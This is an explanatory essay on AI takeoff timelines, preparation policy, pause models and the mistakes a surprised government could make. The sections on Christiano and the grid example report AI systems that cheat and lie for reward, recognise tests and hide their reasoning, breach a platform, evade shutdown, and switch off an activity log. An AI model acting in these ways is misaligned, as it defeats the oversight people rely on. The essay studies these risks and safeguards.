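Suppose a task would take people 36 months, but only 12 are available. If AI does half the work ten times faster, that half takes 1.8 months, but the other half still takes 18. The total is about 20 months, so the task isn't finished in time. If AI does nine-tenths of the work ten times faster, the total is about 7 months, and the task is finished in time. The table gives the total in months for several shares of the work.

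| Share of the work AI does | AI ten times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| Two-thirds | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| Three-quarters | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Nine-tenths | 6.8 | 3.6 |

If AI is ten times faster, it must do about 74 percent of the work for the task to finish in time. Even an infinitely fast AI would have to do 67 percent. A government in this position would gain more by finding ways for AI to do more of the work than by buying a faster system.

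The calculation assumes that the AI is available from the first day. If it arrives after six months, people will have done six months of the work, and 30 months of work will remain. With AI doing nine-tenths of the remainder, the task takes 11.7 months in total, which leaves about nine days to spare. If the AI arrived a month later, the task would not be finished in time.

AI might also make the danger arrive sooner. If it cut the time available from 12 months to 6, the work would finish late even in the case where AI does nine-tenths of it. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep up with attack in largely digital fields such as computer security, since AI can speed up both. Biology is less favourable to defence because, although AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

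Supervision may be another slow part of preparation. AI could produce safety research far faster than people can read it, and some of the results might be convincing but wrong. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, tries to estimate how much of this research output people would have to supervise. If humans must check every important result, the task will take at least as long as their checking. They could use AI to check AI, but Chan and colleagues describe doing so reliably as an unsolved problem.

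AI will therefore probably help least with work that needs votes, factories or trained officials, and even for technical work the share used in the calculation is a guess.

### Starting before the warning

The simplest way to close the gap is to start earlier. In the first example, people can finish the 36-month task in time without any help from AI if they begin 24 months before the warning.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the usual objection, that the work may prove unnecessary, by arguing that much of it takes few resources. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a government will need a plan, writing it is worthwhile on average as long as the harm from needing it and not having it would be more than ten times the effort of writing it. They compare waiting for certainty with trying to buy home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door.

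Early work could also lock in the wrong rules, since lawmakers would be regulating systems that did not yet exist. One solution is to agree now on a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest defining in advance an event that would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, people might see a series of modest advances and never agree that anything serious was happening. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. This suggests that such a condition could be met fairly soon, although the company rated its own work and its measure is not the same as the one in the example.

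A rule of this kind works only if someone outside the companies can see when the condition is met. This is the first of three policy priorities that Chan and colleagues set out in their paper, published on 28 September 2026. Companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and existing reporting laws either do not cover that use adequately or do not specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring figures on:

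- how much of the research AI produces and how fast efficiency is improving
- how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour
- how people supervise AI systems that influence major research decisions
- incidents involving systems in internal use

Governments could also place independent auditors inside the companies. American bank and nuclear regulators offer models for this kind of supervision.

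Visibility adds warning time but does not complete any preparation by itself. Chan and colleagues' third priority, preparing society to adapt, covers some of the work, including emergency plans for loss of control, geopolitical instability and large job losses; medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks; and legal safeguards on how governments use AI. They argue that many such safeguards take years to establish and would come too late if work started only after the dangerous abilities arrived.

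### Shortening the work

Preparation can also go faster, and some of the obstacles are administrative. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, civil servants in sensitive American and British posts could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Governments could revise their security and purchasing rules, arrange confidential access to future models, and train staff before an emergency. Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop safe ways of using AI in policy work. In the calculation above, these measures increase the share of the work that AI can do.

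Officials may still refuse good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some politicians to distrust AI or to follow its advice only when they like it. They note that politicians already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology. Building trust takes time and could easily go too far, because an official who accepted everything an AI system recommended would no longer be supervising it.

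Public money can help with the technical work. Chan and colleagues suggest supporting alignment and safety research with tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power and promises to buy successful products. Such support might shorten the 18 months needed to devise a safety test, but it would do little to shorten the year needed to train inspectors.

### Lengthening the response window

The remaining option is to slow AI development near the critical point. Chan and colleagues make this their second priority, and their proposals include a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. In the section on growth models, five software doublings, each faster than the last, took about 11 months, so a safety method needing 18 months was seven months late. A limit of one doubling every four months would stretch those five doublings to 20 months, and the method would be ready two months early.

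Regulators would first need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate. They might also need the power and the technical means to stop particular research jobs inside a data centre. Each of these tools takes time to develop, so governments would have to build them before knowing whether they would use them. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured.

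Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country, with its allies, could build a large lead and then give up part of it to proceed more cautiously, perhaps after promising to share the benefits with its rivals. They also propose starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers find more of the possible software improvements now, AI will have fewer left to find later, and the feedback loop can progress less before limited computing power slows it. This could lower the peak rate of change and lengthen the response window. But it would also bring human-level AI closer, so it helps only if it lengthens the response window by more than it shortens the warning.

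In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Outside evaluators could give earlier warning, but they do not slow progress. The other two steps could allow more time to prepare, but both require competitors to agree. Some companies did pause parts of their work in 2026.

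The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a far longer delay. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) would put off superintelligence until 2040. That is a little over 13 years from the autumn of 2026, enough to complete the 42-month sequence of test, law and inspection more than three times. Institutions would have time to make mistakes and correct them, whereas a pause of a few months would be too short for that.

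A delay of that length would require rivals to comply for more than a decade, and each would want proof that the others were doing so. Chan and colleagues cite the plan when discussing how to verify such agreements and deter rivals from expanding automated AI research. States would have to negotiate the agreement and build the means to verify it before the delay could begin, so they would need to start preparing long in advance. If takeoff began before they finished, they would need a shorter pause to complete this work.

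### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Waiting also has a downside, because people continue to die of conditions that advanced AI might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs these deaths against the benefit of safer AI. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first.

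His model counts only the interests of people already alive. Without superintelligence, they live another 40 years on average, which corresponds to a 2.5 percent chance of death each year. If superintelligence arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives a longer average life as long as the chance of disaster is below about 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people would otherwise have.

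The answer becomes much more cautious when people can wait for safety research. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. About 2.5 percent of people would die of other causes in that year, and because a launch has only an 80 percent chance of success, the loss from those deaths is equivalent to about 2 points. The benefit barely exceeds this loss, so the best delay is short. Bostrom's formula for this version of the model gives the following delays, in years.

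| Initial risk of disaster | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Under the formula, the optimal delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses slowly. The delay is short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves so little that an immediate launch is optimal even at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone.

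A short recommended delay can leave a great deal of danger, because the risk that remains when waiting stops being worthwhile depends only on how fast safety research is progressing. The remaining risk is about 69 percent if risk falls by 1 percent a year, 19 percent if it falls by 10 percent a year, 3.4 percent if it falls by 50 percent a year, and 1 percent if it falls by 90 percent a year.

Bostrom then lets the rate of progress vary over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can work only on weaker systems, so he assumes moderate progress. Once they have AGI, he expects weeks to months of very rapid progress, because they can test it directly and use its abilities in their own research. He then expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year, slow to about its pre-AGI rate for several years, and then become very slow.

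A worked example shows why this pattern favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 30 percent when AGI becomes available. For three months it falls at a rate of 90 percent a year, which brings it to about 17 percent. Over the next year it halves, to about 8 percent. Progress then slows to 10 percent a year. In the simple model, waiting at that rate is worthwhile only while the risk is above 19 percent, so the best pause is 15 months. If progress had been 10 percent a year from the beginning, the best pause would have been about four and a half years, and the risk at launch would still have been 19 percent.

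Bostrom tried eight scenarios that differed in when AGI arrived and how fast safety improved. In these, he also gave less weight to benefits in the distant future and to each extra year added to an already long life. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best pause was a few months to a few years. If developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best approach was often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting there sooner and pausing afterwards.

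In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it repeatedly. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of causing disaster passes four times out of five. The best policy is to set no fixed launch date, wait after failures, and launch after enough passes. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

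Critics first object that the model leaves out concern for descendants and for humanity's survival, which many people have regardless of how long they themselves will live. Even a modest concern of this kind lengthens the best delay. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, the best delay grows to almost 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Bostrom has replied that he doesn't endorse the model's narrower standpoint all things considered, but regards it as one part of a fuller view.

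Averaging also hides who benefits. In the simplest model, a future in which 3 percent of people live 1,400 years and the rest die immediately counts as better than the present, because the average is 42 years instead of 40. Critics add that Bostrom should have estimated how likely medicine is to extend life substantially without superintelligence. He does find that the best pause becomes longer if death rates fall sharply once AGI is available, but he assigns no probability to such a fall.

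Bostrom's assumption that safety research will advance in a burst after AGI arrives matters most to the argument about preparation. He gives plausible reasons for it but no measurements. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, so access to the real system may help researchers less than he supposes. His model also covers only the risk that safety research can reduce. The arrival of AGI does not make it quicker to pass laws, negotiate treaties or train inspectors, and hurrying towards AGI would leave less time to do so. His advice suits work that needs the finished system, but other work is better started early.

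Bostrom warns that pauses could backfire in practice. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Development could move to secret programmes or less cooperative countries. If computing hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance abruptly once the pause ended. A government-imposed halt could last longer but carries a greater risk of becoming permanent, and an international ban might require oppressive enforcement.

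He prefers that the leading developer use its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months. The best pause in the worked example lasts 15 months, so the leader would need its rivals to pause too.

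## Mistakes a surprised society could make

A government that recognises human-level AI late has to make decisions with whatever rules, tests and trained staff it already has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ten "grand challenges" that such a government might face: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power, the lock-in of values, AI agents and digital minds, the governance of space, new competitive pressures, disruption to how people form beliefs, abundance, and problems nobody has foreseen. Abundance is on the list because people can waste the opportunities it brings. A development counts as a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between immediate human extinction and the best outcome a perfectly moral and cooperative civilisation could produce.

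The table sets out six mistakes that a surprised society could make in response.

| Mistake | Closest grand challenge | Does the harm require misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving authority to AI before establishing its alignment | AI takeover | Mostly yes |
| Letting one group gain a decisive advantage | Concentration of power | No |
| Starting a conflict out of fear of a rival | Highly destructive technologies | No |
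| Fixing lasting rules in haste | Lock-in of values, governance of space | No |
| Deciding the treatment of possibly sentient AI by default | AI agents and digital minds | No |
| Overreacting with bans or emergency powers | Concentration of power, if the powers last | No |

Five of the six mistakes could happen even if AI did exactly what its owners asked. Obedience would make some of them worse, because AI would carry out orders that human soldiers or officials might refuse.

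### Giving authority to AI before establishing its alignment

An unprepared government cannot reliably tell whether a powerful AI system is aligned, so it has to judge the system by its behaviour. It may also feel that it cannot wait. Refusing to use powerful AI while other countries and companies use it has its own risks, as Christiano said in a lecture covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

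That lecture was one of three Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026 as part of the annual Hinton Lectures. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that even an American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

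His first reason is speed. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than the field had advanced in the previous decade. He also cited a test based on freelance jobs of about ten hours, in which the share AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2 percent to around 40 percent in a year. He put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two-thirds, up from a half two months before, though he described the data as weak. Three researchers from METR reached a similar conclusion after weeks with Anthropic's private records, but they could not publish the results, so outsiders cannot check them.

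Christiano's second reason is the way companies train AI. Training rewards high scores, and he argues that models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face's platform. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would.

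Testing may not reveal the problem, because AI systems can detect a test and adjust their behaviour. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. In an interview for BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says he expects people to find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow before long, which would leave them relying on AI to check AI.

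Christiano said in the lectures that his probabilities, like anyone's, are subjective opinions, and that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events could supply a figure. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at something like a coin flip, but he expects them to be slower and the chance to be lower. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. Interviewed by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, two months later, he said the risk of takeover within a year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He worded the event differently in September and November, so comparing the figures shows only roughly how far his view had moved.

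Many people who accept that AI systems cheat doubt that cheating would lead to a takeover. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi largely agrees with Christiano but lists several ways Christiano's scenario could end well. A system that had seized control of its own scoring might have no use for more power. It might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time to repair the damage. Infobae cites the technology site Gizmodo as saying that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that observation.

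Whether people can reverse the mistake depends on how soon they notice it. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a misaligned AI system that hid its aims could copy itself and compromise the means of shutting it down before anyone noticed. The political difficulty could be just as great. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument, from his second lecture, that such a system could recruit human allies and obscure what was happening. The public might not know whether to blame the AI, the companies or a government abusing its powers.

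Useful preparation would include tests that still work when a system recognises them, and a practised way of slowing development. Christiano thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which would leave little time to work out how to slow down after the danger appears. He would therefore slow development now, until a way to slow it later is in place. Companies would stop training larger and smarter models, but people could keep the AI they already have.

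### Where a rapid catastrophe could be stopped

A dangerous system also needs knowledge and access before it can do great harm. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks a rapid catastrophe, meaning one that takes anywhere from minutes to a couple of weeks, into six conditions. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer and at the University of Tartu, wrote the paper to argue for a policy.

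| Condition | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| T1. A superintelligent system is running | A halt to development beforehand |
| T2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe | Keeping critical knowledge out of its training data and reach |
| T3. If it does not, it learns enough quickly | Slow physical experiments, limits on probing other systems |
| T4. It quickly gains control of something capable of causing a catastrophe | Separate human approvals, physical keys, minimal permissions |
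| T5. Its knowledge and control are together sufficient | Nothing further, once it has enough of both |
| T6. It soon uses them to do harm | Alignment |

A catastrophe follows within weeks if all the conditions hold, though only one of T2 and T3 is needed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that T1, T4 and T6 each have a 50 percent chance, and that the system has the same chance of having or quickly gaining the knowledge it needs. If these chances are independent, the whole sequence has a 6.25 percent chance. If a frightened government had already put the system in charge of its power grid or weapons, T4 would already be met and the chance would double to 12.5 percent.

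Luuk thinks T3 and T4 are the best places to intervene. His simulation models research as a search through ideas that each take a fixed time to test. An agent picks the best available idea with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. An agent with β = 0.9 finds useful ideas 1.7 times as fast as one with β = 0.1 when half the ideas are useful, and 4.8 times as fast when a tenth are. However rare useful ideas become, the advantage never exceeds nine times, the ratio of the two β values.

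In a simulated digital task, ten compulsory approvals cut the smarter agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The fixed delays slowed it proportionally more because it wasted little time elsewhere. When each test took 100 times as long, as physical experiments might, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital case.

The ninefold limit follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence as choosing well among ideas that take equally long to test. A real superintelligence might design one experiment to answer ten questions, or answer some questions by reasoning alone. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves out such reasoning, the reuse of earlier discoveries, and races between competitors. He also accepts that purely digital attacks could avoid most of the delays, so he wants critical digital actions to require a physical key or a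 second person's approval.

These safeguards address only a rapid catastrophe. An AI system might instead take years to gain control. The chain also leaves out a slow loss of human influence and the misuse of power by people authorized to direct AI.

### Letting one group gain a decisive advantage

A company, state or faction could gain a decisive advantage without anyone else deciding to allow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies on the same growth curve, one ahead of the other. Under exponential growth, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio rises too. For economies of size e^(t²), a lead of one unit of time makes the leader about 3 times as large at the start, 20 times as large one unit later and 150 times as large after two. A regulator who saw a threefold lead and took one unit of time to respond would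 by then face a twentyfold lead.

Military power might grow in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that ten billion drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person alive, would take up about 160,000 cubic metres. A large aircraft hangar holds about 250,000. Nobody can yet build such an arsenal, but a group with advanced factories could probably hide one that compact.

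Obedient AI would also remove an old limit on dictators by replacing most of the soldiers and officials whose support they have always needed and could lose. An insider could hide instructions in military AI and use them to seize power later. If AI systems did most work, workers would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed, and income would go mainly to the owners of land and capital.

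This mistake would be very hard to undo, because the winners would control the forces that might remove them. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies, so their loyalty would never fade.

To prevent this, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping access to the best AI open to many groups. Wider access reduces this risk but also puts dangerous abilities in more hands. Daniel Kokotajlo's plan for a long slowdown also aims to spread power widely and keep the transition reversible, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Even under that plan, only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, so the public would need some source of influence other than its labour.

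The main weakness of the two-economy model is that it leaves out copying. Christiano told Patel that a company that built very powerful AI and delayed its release could well lose the system, or the method of building it, to leaks or theft. A stolen copy could end the company's lead in days. A decisive advantage therefore requires either better security than he thinks the companies have or growth too fast for thieves to catch up. The world would still not be safe after a theft, because a cautious developer might then feel unable to stop.

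### Starting a conflict out of fear

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage soon may decide to attack while it still can. Suppose two states equally share something worth 100, so peace gives each 50. In a war now, each side has an even chance of taking everything but loses 30 in the fighting, so attacking is worth 20 on average. If there is a chance p that the rival will soon gain the advantage and take everything, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − p), and attacking looks better once p exceeds 60 percent. A leader whose advisers raised their estimate from 40 to 70 percent over a weekend would switch from waiting to attacking, even if the rival had done nothing new.

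Technology could also change the cost of war. In this example, attacking never looks better than peace if war costs 50 or more, which is roughly how nuclear deterrence works. With an effective enough missile defence, a state could strike first without fearing retaliation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that its rivals might attack before the defence was ready. They also describe the older danger, often called Thucydides's trap, of a leading power going to war to stop a challenger overtaking it.

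Surprise can lower or raise the risk that a state will strike a rival. A state that knows nothing of its rival's progress has no reason to strike. The danger is greatest when leaders learn enough to be frightened but have no time to find out more. Measures that make AI progress visible could therefore increase the danger at first, unless they also give each side a way to check what the other intends.

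The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, recommends creating ways to detect covert development and agreeing on procedures for a crisis, and warns against improvising channels between governments. It cites a precedent from November 2024, when the United States and China agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. That agreement covers only nuclear decisions and doesn't let either state inspect the other's data centres, which would provide the information needed to lower p.

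Christiano worries about a related trap that need not involve fighting. The United States might conclude that further development was unsafe after an adversary had already obtained the technology. It would then have to either continue developing something it considered dangerous or stop while the adversary went on. Gibbs reports that Christiano considers this one of the most likely routes to disaster.

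The blogger thezvi thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up, even if the leading American laboratories paused for a substantial period, though theft could change that. If that is right, the fear behind this mistake would usually be unfounded, but it could still start a war. A stronger reason to doubt that leaders would make this mistake is that they might be unwilling to attack a nuclear power because of a forecast about software. The deaths from such a war would be permanent, even if governments later ended it and repaired any broken treaties.

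### Fixing rules in haste

Rapid growth would make some neglected questions suddenly important. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would give people more than a billion times as much energy as they use today. A rule about who may build solar farms in space, written in a hurry when few people thought it important, could determine who gets almost all the energy anyone will ever use.

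Early choices can last even if nobody plans to preserve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that old technical standards and Section 230, an American liability law, still shape the internet. Nobody has settled who is liable when an AI agent causes harm, or whether a country must hand over an agent that has crossed its border. If millions of these agents appeared within weeks, a government would probably copy its existing rules for software or employees, and businesses would then organise around that choice.

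Advanced AI could make a society's mistakes much harder to correct. Two states might entrust a treaty to AI systems that would keep enforcing it indefinitely, even after both states regretted it. An emergency could also lead the great powers to create a world government. Its constitution might last an extremely long time, because the government would have no competitors and could use AI to defend itself. Even honest errors in the constitution could therefore do lasting harm.

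Drafting the rules early would let people debate them before anyone knew who would gain. Expiry dates would also help, because a bad first rule would need new support to continue. For example, every claim to a site in space could lapse after five years unless an international body renewed it. An ordinary law can also require review, but the people who profit from it will usually defend it.

However, delaying a rule can have equally permanent effects. Without one, the first company to cover a stretch of ocean or orbit with solar farms would physically possess it, and later arrivals would struggle to challenge that possession. A rough temporary rule may therefore be better than a careful one that comes too late. The prediction of near-permanent lock-in is also uncertain, because no state has ever had a law enforced by AI that its successors could not switch off.

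### Deciding the treatment of possibly sentient AI by default

Nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system has feelings, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build vast numbers of AI systems anyway. Customers may want companions that seem to have feelings, which would encourage companies to build AI that acts as if it has them, whether or not it does. But owners also benefit when AI denies being sentient or says it wants to serve, and they could train it to do so even if this were false. In either case, what an AI system said about itself would be poor evidence of whether it has feelings.

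A sudden arrival would let these commercial choices become the rule before any legislature had discussed them. The number of AI systems affected could be very large, since Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to the treatment of factory-farmed chickens. Basic legal ideas would also be unclear. Nobody has agreed whether an AI system has died if a company deletes it but keeps a stored copy with its memories, or how to weigh the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies.

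A government could also make the opposite mistake and give rights to systems without feelings. This might prevent engineers from correcting or shutting down dangerous systems, and the systems' owners could use the rights to gain influence.

Useful preparation would include research into signs of sentience, a ban on training AI to give a convenient answer about its own experience, and temporary protections that require few resources. A society could later change its policy and restore stored copies of AIs, but this would not undo suffering that had already happened.

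Surprise may not contribute much to this mistake. People have had far longer to think about the treatment of farm animals, and industrial farming still developed. More time would help only if people used it and were willing to make sacrifices because of what they learned. It is also possible that no digital system can feel anything, in which case the problem would not exist.

### Overreacting

A frightened government might also ban useful AI or take powers it never gives up. Leaders who had dismissed the danger for years would want to show they were in control, and voters might encourage them. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, and that four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if those rules slow development.

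The dilemma existed well before the events of 2026. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risk. Research might take decades to produce a mature understanding of the dangers. He proposed that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products. This approach prepares people to change a rule quickly, but they need enough time to see how each version works.

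The scope of a restriction matters a great deal. Rodriguez notes that a government could stop companies from building more powerful AI while letting people use today's systems as before. A ban on all advanced AI would also take it away from doctors and people defending computer networks. Officials who had worked out the difference beforehand could choose the narrower restriction on the first day.

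A legislature can repeal a ban fairly easily, although the discoveries the ban delayed may come too late for some patients. Emergency powers are more dangerous. Surveillance that helps find a bioterrorist can also identify dissenters, and a government could use AI to enforce its orders with little need for public cooperation. An emergency order could therefore give one group the decisive advantage the order was supposed to prevent. Expiry dates and independent courts would help if they were in place before the emergency.

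Underreaction looks more likely at present. Wiblin expected the Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November 2026 elections. A major AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. These obstacles restrict presidential emergency orders much less than ordinary legislation, so a surprise could turn years of inaction into a sudden overreaction. There is also no neutral way to identify an overreaction in advance. Christiano considers an immediate slowdown prudent, but someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away would call it a panic.

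### One decision over twelve months and over four weeks

Suppose an AI company tells the American government that its newest system can find and repair weaknesses in power grid software faster than any human team. Intelligence agencies believe a rival state will soon have AI that can attack those grids. The government must decide whether to let the system make repairs without a person approving each one.

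With twelve months to decide, independent evaluators spend the first three months testing the system. They find that it sometimes switches off the activity log to speed up repairs. The company retrains it, and the evaluators spend two more months testing the new version. One electricity company then uses it for 1,000 repairs a week over twelve weeks, with an engineer approving each repair. Meanwhile Congress passes a law that limits who may give the system orders and ends its authority after a year. Diplomats tell the rival state what the system does and show its experts evidence that the system cannot attack foreign networks. In the last months, engineers practise running the grid with the system switched off.

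With only four weeks, there is no time for most of this. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed that companies share each new model with a standards body 30 days before launch. Even that review would end two days after the four weeks were up. The evaluators get one week and may still find the problem with the log, but the company has no time to fix it and have them retest the system. The president gives the system its authority through an emergency order with no end date.

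| Check | Over twelve months | Over four weeks | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test, repair and second test | Five months or more | One week, no second test | Trusting misaligned AI |
| Trial with human approval | 12,000 repairs | 1,000 repairs | Trusting misaligned AI |
| Law on who may give orders | Passed after debate | None | Decisive advantage |
| Explanation to the rival state | Given, with evidence | None | Conflict out of fear |
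| End date | One year | None | Hasty rules, lasting emergency powers |
| Practice without the system | Several weeks | None | Dependence that prevents a shutdown |

A shorter trial is more likely to miss rare failures. If the system makes a dangerous change about once in 10,000 repairs, a twelve-week trial has about a 70 percent chance of including at least one, while a one-week trial has less than a 10 percent chance. Neither trial would detect a system that behaved well only while engineers were watching.

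Tests for misalignment might find nothing wrong with an obedient system, but every other check would work as well on it as on a misaligned one. The president could still order an obedient system to cut off an opponent's city, and the rival could still mistake its activity for preparations to attack.

Taking longer is also risky, since the rival might attack in the second month, while the grid is still unprotected. But four weeks is long enough to decide on a more limited arrangement, in which the system proposes repairs and engineers continue to approve them. At ten minutes each, approving 1,000 repairs a week would take about 167 hours, or the full working week of just over four engineers. A country with a hundred such electricity companies would need about 420 engineers, and it could find them within four weeks only if it had already trained them.

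## History: sudden advances in past technologies

Past technologies provide evidence on two parts of the argument. Records of their performance show how often progress has jumped, and the history of nuclear fission shows how governments behaved when an enormously powerful weapon arrived within seven years of the discovery that made it possible.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group looked for trends likely to contain jumps by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of graphs with abrupt rises. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, this produced about ninety suggestions, many of which the group left out because it could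 not find data.

To measure a jump, the researchers compared each new record with the earlier rate of progress. For example, if the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 adds 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of a hundred years or more "large". A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-established trend. If earlier records are sparse or erratic, a new one far from the trend is not very surprising.

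| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events account for the 14 large, robust jumps, because some events affected more than one trend. They range from the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, to a superconductor from 1987.

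### Three of the jumps

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, brought a jump in the speed of sending a short message equivalent to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. Until then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. But Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the cable needed 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. Whether the cable was a sudden advance therefore depends on the measure. It also stopped working after about a month.

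The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. For carrying military cargo, this was 351 years ahead of the previous trend, although aircraft had been improving for 16 years. The Wright brothers' first aircraft, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the ocean. Aircraft kept getting faster, but they couldn't set an Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace thinks someone watching rockets improve could have predicted that the first intercontinental missile would bring a similar jump. AI's practical abilities could likewise jump after steady progress, if one missing ability had been holding everything else back.

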